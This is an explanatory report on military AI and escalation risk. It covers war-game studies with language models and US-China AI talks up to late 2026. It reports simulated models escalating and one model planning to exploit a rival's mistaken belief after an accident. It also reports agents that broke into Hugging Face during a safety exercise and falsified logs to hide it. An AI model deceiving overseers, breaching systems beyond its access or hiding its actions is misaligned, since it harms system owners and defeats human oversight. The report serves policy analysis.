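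The result suggests that training can reduce automation bias but does not prove it, because the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did and knew more about AI. They were also students identifying pictures, not officers in combat. A more accurate machine will not necessarily solve the problem, since operators have little reason to question a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a machine that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

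The best-known case of a person rejecting a false machine warning happened on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles. US-Soviet relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov's orders, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm.

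Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. According to Physics Today, he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, he distrusted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. He judged the warning using what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin and how far he could trust his equipment. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed the warning on, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

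A calculation with invented numbers shows why his doubt made sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites detect every real attack but also give a false alarm once every 1,000 days. False alarms are then 100 times as common as real ones, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If ground radar that detects 99% of real attacks then shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

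The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, there is a 50% chance that a satellite alarm is real, before anyone checks the radar. Tension between governments therefore makes a false alarm more dangerous, even if the equipment is just as reliable.

Human judgement can also make things worse. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Keeping a person in charge prevents disasters only if that person has the time and training to judge whether the machine is right.

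### An error that looks like an order

An autonomous drone might fire on a foreign ship because of a software fault. The ship's government would not know about the fault and would probably assume that someone had ordered the attack. If it retaliated, the country that owned the drone might see the retaliation as unprovoked, because it had never meant to attack.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated a nuclear crisis in which accidental escalation could look deliberate. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance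 of replacing it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning or a large but limited nuclear campaign, and an accident turned it into total war. Both of those crises were already extreme, so they are better evidence of how accidents widen a war than of how they start one.

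The models did not always try to correct the false impression. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to use this to secure its gains. A real government might be tempted to do the same. Even if it truthfully said that an attack was an accident, its rival might not believe it, because a government that had ordered a limited attack could say the same thing.

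### Systems that react to each other

Two systems could also escalate a confrontation even if both worked as designed. An American drone might move closer to a Chinese drone to keep it in view. The Chinese drone's software might classify this as a threat and switch on a targeting radar. The American software might then classify the radar as a sign of attack and fire. The designers could easily miss this danger because neither country can test its software against the other's secret software.

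No public experiment with real American and Chinese weapons tests how military AI could start or widen a war, but simulations in which language models play rival countries offer a rough comparison. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model control all eight fictional nations in each run, which covered 14 simulated days. The nations could negotiate, disarm, build up their forces or attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

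All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Military capacity rose in every scenario, including one that began without an attack. Nuclear strikes were rare or absent in the four models with safety training. In the scenario without an initial attack, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training.

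Some of this behaviour is easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training. When they instructed it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. But tension still rose during the game, and a commander who wanted aggressive options could leave the instruction out.

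In 95% of Payne's newer and more detailed games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

These numbers come from a game whose rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne did not test human players under the same rules, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Even under these rules, when two copies of GPT-5.2 played a crisis over an alliance, neither went beyond nuclear threats and posturing in 40 turns.

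*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a war game. A total of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, faced a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. The teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and caused militia casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis.

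The results of this study are more mixed than Payne's description of the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' choices on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Describing the imaginary team members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices, which is a good reason not to use the models as stand-ins for particular leaders.

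The experts also gave some cause for concern, because their recommendations did not differ significantly between teams told that the AI weapon was very accurate and teams told that it was not.

None of these games shows how a real military command would behave. Commanders have staff, lawyers and superiors, and can often wait for more information, while the models had to pick from a fixed list every turn. As Payne notes, nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. Armed forces are more likely to use them to summarise reports and suggest options, so it matters how often officers would follow a bad suggestion, which the games did not test.

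The models are also a poor guide to Chinese systems. All came from American or French companies, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English. The games show that a model's behaviour can change sharply with the situation and the instructions. A military that tests a model in one kind of crisis should not assume it will behave the same way in another.

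### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state being able to strike back after an attack. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles make this possible because an enemy cannot easily find them. AI could make them easier to find by searching large amounts of sonar, satellite and radar data for faint traces. A government that believed a rival could find most of its nuclear forces might put those forces on higher alert, build more of them, or plan to launch as soon as it received warning of an attack. A false alarm would then be much more likely to cause a war.

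Tracking has to be extremely good before a first strike looks safe. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker can expect five launchers to survive and has only about a 0.5% chance of destroying all 50. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60%, so the last improvements in tracking matter far more than the earlier ones.

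The chances of detecting each submarine might not be independent, because one new method could expose a whole fleet at once and one good decoy could defeat that method everywhere. A country hiding its missiles can also use AI to plan their movements and learn what its rival can see.

Fear of the technology may matter more than what it can do. Neither government will reveal how well it can track the other, so a cautious planner may assume the worst. China has more reason to worry than the United States because it has far fewer warheads. Its work on an early-warning system and its apparent decision to deploy a few dozen warheads are consistent with this fear, though they could have other causes.

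### Fear of a rival's lead in AI

Neither the United States nor China can credibly promise not to exploit a future lead in AI, so a government that feared falling behind might be tempted to attack early. It could start by sabotaging data centres or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The other side might treat even a limited attack as the start of a wider war.

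Some simulated leaders reasoned this way. In one of Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a country that had just acquired nuclear weapons, partly to remove the threat. In Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted. However, their instructions told them that the opportunity might not come again, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

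GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where using tactical nuclear weapons was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The games also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Preventive war over AI is the most speculative of the dangers in this section. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, which is some reassurance. A lead in AI would also be harder to recognise than a nuclear monopoly, and an attack on data centres would not erase what the rival's engineers knew.

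### From a machine error to a nuclear alert near Taiwan

The following scenario starts like Lamparth and colleagues' wargame and carries it further. The right-hand column shows who could stop it at each step.

| What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|
| During a Chinese exercise near Taiwan, dozens of militia boats approach an American carrier group. Software on a destroyer labels one of them an attack drone. | The operator could compare the label with the camera image. |
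| The operator has only seconds and approves the shot. The boat's crew dies. | The captain could require a warning shot or a second check before anyone fires. |
| A Chinese commander assumes that Washington ordered the attack. His software identifies aircraft leaving the carrier as a second strike. | The American commander could explain the error by radio. The Chinese commander could wait for orders from Beijing. |
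| China fires missiles at the destroyer. The United States bombs launchers and radars on the Chinese coast. | Leaders in Beijing could refuse to approve the missile attack, and the American president could refuse to approve the bombing. |
| Some of the launchers can carry nuclear warheads. Beijing fears an attack on its nuclear forces, moves mobile missiles out of their bases and fits them with warheads. | American planners could avoid these launchers. Chinese leaders could keep the warheads in storage. |
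| American software rates the missile movements as preparation for a launch. The United States raises its nuclear alert level. | American officials could ask Beijing what the movements mean. The president could leave the alert level unchanged. |

The fifth step is possible because China has missiles, such as the DF-26, that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An American officer may see a DF-26 launcher as a threat to ships, while a Chinese officer sees it as part of China's nuclear deterrent.

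The machine error affects only one boat. People make most of the later decisions and have many chances to stop. If each of the six steps had an independent 50% chance of ending the crisis, only 1 crisis in 64 would reach a nuclear alert. But the same fear and shortage of time could make people less likely to stop at every step. If the chance of stopping at each step fell to 25%, about 1 crisis in 6 would reach a nuclear alert.

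### How military AI could make war less likely

AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Warning software could compare satellite data with radar, much as Petrov did, and alert officers within seconds when the two disagree. In the earlier calculation, if satellites and radar each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days and their errors were independent, an alarm from both would have about a 91% chance of being real, against 1% for the satellites alone. The gain would be much smaller if the same AI model processed both signals and made the same mistake with each. Developers also have no data from a real nuclear attack to train or test such a system on.

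Machines do not get tired or frightened. A system that kept showing the Vincennes crew why the aircraft was probably an airliner might have saved the people on board. AI could also take over routine monitoring, leaving officers more alert when they need to make a decision. Better surveillance might calm a crisis by showing that a rival is not preparing to attack, although the same sensors could help a government find the rival's missiles.

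Uncrewed vehicles may make clashes easier to contain because a government can lose one without losing any people. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a navy may also send drones where it would not send sailors, and its rival may be more willing to shoot at them. The resulting increase in clashes could outweigh the benefit of each one being less serious.

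Nobody has good enough data to say whether military AI raises or lowers the risk of war overall. The effect probably depends on how armed forces use it. Software that helps officers check a warning is likely to lower the risk, while software that lets them skip the check is likely to raise it.

### Which dangers talks could reduce

Talks could help most with malfunctions that the other side might mistake for deliberate attacks. Militaries could agree in advance on how to report a malfunction, just as they agree on rules for other incidents at sea and in the air. They could also tell each other how close a ship or aircraft may come before an uncrewed system treats it as a threat. This would make one side's system less likely to trigger a response from the other's, without requiring either side to reveal its software. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions addresses a narrower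 danger, since it does not cover a drone that fires on a patrol boat.

Each military would address automation bias mostly through its own training and testing. US and Chinese experts could still compare methods, and each side would benefit if the other's officers became better at spotting false warnings.

Speed is harder to limit because each military expects to gain an advantage from attacking faster, and neither could easily check whether the other had kept a promise to slow down. Tracking of submarines and missiles is also hard to limit, because a promise not to look for them would be almost impossible to verify. Talks might correct an exaggerated belief about a rival's lead in AI, but they could not remove an actual lead.

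Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control over whether to carry them out. A government that wants more credible threats may therefore have a reason to leave its rival unsure how much its machines can do on their own.

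## Official US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and September 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed three times to start a government dialogue on AI. Public accounts describe only two working sessions, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one during trade talks in September 2026. Neither session led to a limit on any AI system.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023, in Woodside, California, Presidents Biden and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), did not specify what the talks would cover. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the leaders wanted government experts to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The looser Chinese wording left room to raise other matters, such as American trade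 restrictions.

The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese delegation included officials from the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Afterwards the White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the two sides had exchanged views on their approaches to AI safety.

Four people who were there gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. The large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, partly because Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about an emergency channel for AI. But the Chinese officials treated American worries about AI escaping human control as academic, and quickly turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced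 AI chips, which companies need in large numbers to train frontier models.

The newspaper doesn't say which delegation its four sources belonged to. The only participant it names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, so Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently.

Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but Biden left office before it happened. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration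 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes of the talks as modest.

### The 2025 lapse and the return to talks

Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but that it took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and didn't seem particularly interested. As a result, 28 months passed between the two working sessions.

Interest returned in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior official said nobody had yet decided what form the channel would take or how formal it would be.

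The two governments probably had different reasons to be alarmed by Mythos. It showed Washington what a Chinese or stolen model might soon be able to do, while Beijing saw that an American company had a capability Chinese companies lacked. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

American media reported that the Beijing summit would cover three AI topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China notes that neither government confirmed this list. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott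 Bessent more or less confirmed the plan informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Chinese experts did not expect much from the official talks. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She recommended narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to test models for safety, joint exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

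That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) caused real incidents for the governments to discuss. Chinese officials had called this danger theoretical in Geneva. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

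The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Beijing might suspect an American attack if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese systems, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Trump and Xi had agreed to resume talks two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in was not the reason. The idea of an emergency channel also predates it, going back to Woodside. But the incidents made such a channel more urgent and easier to justify to people who doubted that AI systems could escape control.

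Planning for the first session was secretive. Two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side in talks in mid-September, but a White House official said "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid ..." (Reuters, in GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the officials to do little more than agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

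The talks took place as part of trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry named Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as leaders of the new dialogue. It said the two had already held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

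### What Washington and Beijing announced in September

Xi then met Trump in Washington. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its version the next day. The two texts on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ by only a few words.

| | White House | State Council |
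|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed to establish it |
| Scope | exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | agreement to set up a communication channel for SI incidents | agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents |

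Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Other people often use the term for hypothetical systems that far surpass humans, so the American title could suggest a much narrower subject than the administration intends. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI".

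The dates also differ slightly. An exchange in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. China's commerce ministry gave a third deadline, the end of November. Some reports called the November exchange the first, but both governments called it the "next" one, which fits the commerce ministry's account of a session in September.

Both texts commit the governments to exchange views but don't require either government to change a policy. Neither text defines an incident, and the AI passages don't mention weapons. Separately, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

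American and Chinese officials also disagreed about what the dialogue might lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an important pathway for AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing may therefore hope the talks will lead to international rules, which Washington wants to prevent.

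### What happened in November

Bessent set out a more detailed agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go further than a general exchange of views because engineers could use them.

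It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. No public record, agenda or list of participants for a separate AI session has turned up. A new US-China trade council met by video on 13 November, but Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* lists the topics as tariffs, farm trade and unspecified "other issues". The governments may have counted the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen as the exchange. VOA had reported that the next round would likely take place during or around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit there.

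That meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour, and Bessent attended. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

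The next day Bessent was more specific, telling the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

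These statements describe different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part in every military decision made with AI, including whether a patrol drone fires on a boat. The rule about major operations would not cover that drone, and it might allow a general to approve an attack and let machines choose the targets. Chinese reports of Xi's remarks mention human control of AI in general, not military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now, it is safer to treat the understanding as Bessent's description of a conversation than as a settled agreement.

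Trump's comments on AI regulation that week seemed to conflict. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, back at the White House, he said he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", and that he told Fox News both wanted moderate safety regulations. Earlier, in his speech at the APEC summit, he had rejected any globalist regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. The two positions are compatible if he wants a few rules agreed directly with China but none from an international body. He has not said what those rules would be.

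### Why bargaining is hard

Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They have some reason to. Suppose American companies are one year ahead. If each country froze its models at their current level, China would stay a year behind throughout the freeze. If they agreed to stop at the level American companies will reach next year, Chinese companies would have time to catch up. China therefore has a reason to reject the freeze, and the United States has a reason to reject the later limit, even if both governments think unlimited competition is dangerous.

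The United States explicitly aims to keep its lead in AI. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the interview in which he announced the military understanding. Before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

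The US lead can also make it easier for the United States to accept talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. But according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept permanent second place. He thought the modest September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

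Another obstacle is disagreement about which danger matters. Much of the American debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies, with state encouragement, have concentrated on using AI in factories, robots and other products. Sullivan thinks this is why fears of losing control of AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials. They could also argue that American companies should be the ones to stop if they are creating the danger.

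Remler doubts that China has simply chosen a different path. He thinks it is behind because it lacks chips, and points out that leaders of top Chinese AI laboratories have complained about a shortage of computing power, with some saying they may never catch up. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a further suspicion among Americans, hard to disprove in a meeting, that China's focus on applications might conceal a secret AGI programme.

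#### Chip export controls

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

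The Straits Times reported that Bessent's and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's departments helped draft the new restrictions. Bessent therefore leads the American side of the AI dialogue while also having a part in the policy that China most wants to change. Washington considers this consistent because it can share safety methods with China while denying it the chips to build stronger models, but Beijing thinks the United States is asking for cooperation while trying to keep China weak.

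In an April 2026 memo, the White House made its own complaint, accusing Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can copy many of the other model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The White House also said that the copying removed safety protections, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving it. Bessent has gone further, claiming that Chinese models are behind the AI attacks now taking place. American officials may also worry that detailed technical exchanges would help Chinese companies improve their models.

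The chip dispute has not stopped the talks. According to an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, both governments still see practical value in communicating about AI despite the dispute. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned chips, which may have helped the leaders avoid a public argument but did not help settle the dispute.

#### Who attends, and military AI

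The choice of officials affects what a dialogue can settle. In Geneva, the Chinese side sent planners, regulators and party diplomats, who could discuss how China manages AI but could not lift American export controls or speak for the Chinese armed forces. Bessent and He are more senior and can weigh AI against tariffs and other trade issues. This makes a deal easier to reach but exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, China might suspend the AI talks in protest, as it did with nuclear talks in 2024.

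In separate military talks, American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month, officers met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The article mentions misunderstandings and rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, but not AI.

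Because of this division, each group lacks knowledge or authority that the other has. Naval officers could agree on how close a ship may come to an uncrewed vessel, but they may know little about how frontier models fail. Bessent and He can compare ways of testing models, but only the armed forces can carry out a rule on human control of weapons. One advantage of separate groups is that the secrecy around weapons need not stop civilian officials from discussing hackers or biological weapons. Bessent's announcement after the Shenzhen meeting moved military AI back into the political talks, but there was no public sign of how the two militaries would take it up.

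### Whether talks help the other side

Some American critics think China would use talks to gain time or leverage. They say Beijing has repeatedly claimed to be behind and asked for allowances, and Washington has later decided that it conceded too much. The Los Angeles Times gives two examples, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's negotiations with Beijing on cybersecurity. In both cases, American officials came to believe that the agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage. With AI, a Chinese negotiator could ask for looser chip controls in return for safety promises that the United States would struggle to check. Remler does not reject talks, but he wants American negotiators to have realistic expectations and keep to their own national interests.

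Some evidence suggests that summits can delay restrictions. When Trump was asked on 16 November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said that you wouldn't want to insult China "just before you get there". Head Topics also cites American media reports that he had put off tougher limits on chips. But the Commerce Department issued its new rule on the same day, and did not withdraw it in response to China's promise to cooperate on AI. None of the AI commitments announced in 2026 required an American company to slow down. So far, China seems to have gained little from the dialogue at American expense.

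Supporters reply that talking requires little and can show what the other government wants. McGuire has low expectations but thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and can serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. None of this requires the two governments to trust each other, and a participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue, identified as Edelman, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that they do not on these issues, though they share interests.

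The Geneva talks support this argument better than their poor reputation suggests. The American delegation learned that Chinese officials cared more about chips than about runaway AI, or at least wanted to give that impression. The possibility of a bluff weakens the case for talks, because a government that is behind has a motive to play down its ambitions. American analysts can partly correct for this by comparing what Chinese officials say in private with what Chinese laboratories buy, build and publish. They would learn something, for example, if officials called AGI a distant theory while China's leading laboratories complained that they lacked the chips to pursue it.

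## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement between the United States and China on military AI is one sentence long. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 but signed no joint document. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout.

### The American and Chinese texts

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's first readout uses the same wording, except that it says "stressed the need" instead of "affirmed the need". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the two readouts side by side.

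The text around the nuclear sentence differs more. In the American readout, the next sentence commits both leaders to developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", and an earlier one affirms the need to address the risks of AI systems. China's first readout contains neither point, but a day later a spokesperson added both in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Someone who read just the first readout might conclude that Xi had accepted only the nuclear sentence. The overview also uses "affirmed", so the two governments' English wording on nuclear weapons is identical.

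The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI and is linked to it only by appearing among passages on AI. Read literally, it would also rule out an old-fashioned computer that launched missiles by fixed rules.

The sentence does not define human control, set up a way to check it or require either country to change anything. "Maintain" implies that both countries already have human control. Still, Jake Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024) adds that the statement was new for China.

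### What the sentence covers

Some headlines made the agreement sound much broader than it was. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) could leave readers thinking that AI would stay out of nuclear forces. The articles themselves were more careful and referred to decisions, but GZERO Media wrote of decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence is only about using them.

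AI was already part of nuclear command and control in 2024, and the statement did not remove it. SIPRI's researchers found that machine learning already performs support tasks in many of these systems. The table applies the plain meaning of the Lima sentence to each main function. Neither government has published its own interpretation.

| Function | What AI might do | Position under the Lima statement |
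|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a heat signal is a missile launch | Open. Reporting an attack is not a decision to use a nuclear weapon, even if a false report leads to one. |
| Intelligence analysis | Infer from satellite images that a rival is preparing to attack | Open, for the same reason. |
| Option planning | Match missiles with targets and recommend a strike | Unclear. A leader still chooses, but software that removes or ranks the options makes part of the choice. |
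| The decision | Order a nuclear strike without a human order | Covered. This is what the statement rules out. |
| Transmission of orders | Check that an order is genuine and send it to missile crews | Open if a person gave the order. A machine that issued its own order would violate the statement. |
| Delivery systems | Steer a missile or underwater drone, or choose a new target on the way | Open for steering. Unclear for a new target, because a person decided to use the weapon but not where. |

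Delivery systems are also a practical concern. An unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), records the United States complaining on 3 November 2025 that Russia had just tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. A weapon that travels for a long time out of contact might have to make choices that a ballistic missile never faces. Russia is not a party to the Lima statement, and the statement does not clearly stop the United States or China from building a similar drone.

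An order given in advance is also hard to classify. A leader who feared being killed in a surprise attack might instruct a computer to launch if it detected nuclear explosions in the capital and lost contact with the government. A human would have made the decision, perhaps years earlier, but a machine would judge whether the conditions had been met. Either government could claim that such a system complied with the Lima sentence. This is a serious gap, because fear of losing the leadership is probably the best reason any government has to automate a launch.

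The statement also doesn't cover steps short of using a nuclear weapon that make war more likely. For example, software could recommend raising the alert level or fitting warheads to mobile missiles.

### When a person only approves the machine's answer

Suppose a warning system reports that 40 missiles will land in 12 minutes. Planning software offers three responses, all nuclear strikes, and marks one as the best. After a short call with advisers, who see the same screen, the president approves the recommended strike. This satisfies the Lima sentence because a human made the decision, but the software supplied the evidence and the options, and nobody had an independent way to check them.

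Human control is meant to stop mistaken launches, and how well it does so depends on how often leaders reject bad advice. If a system wrongly recommended a nuclear strike once every ten years and leaders rejected 99% of these recommendations, a mistaken launch would happen on average once every 1,000 years. If they rejected only half, it would happen on average once every 20 years. Either case would count as human control under the Lima statement.

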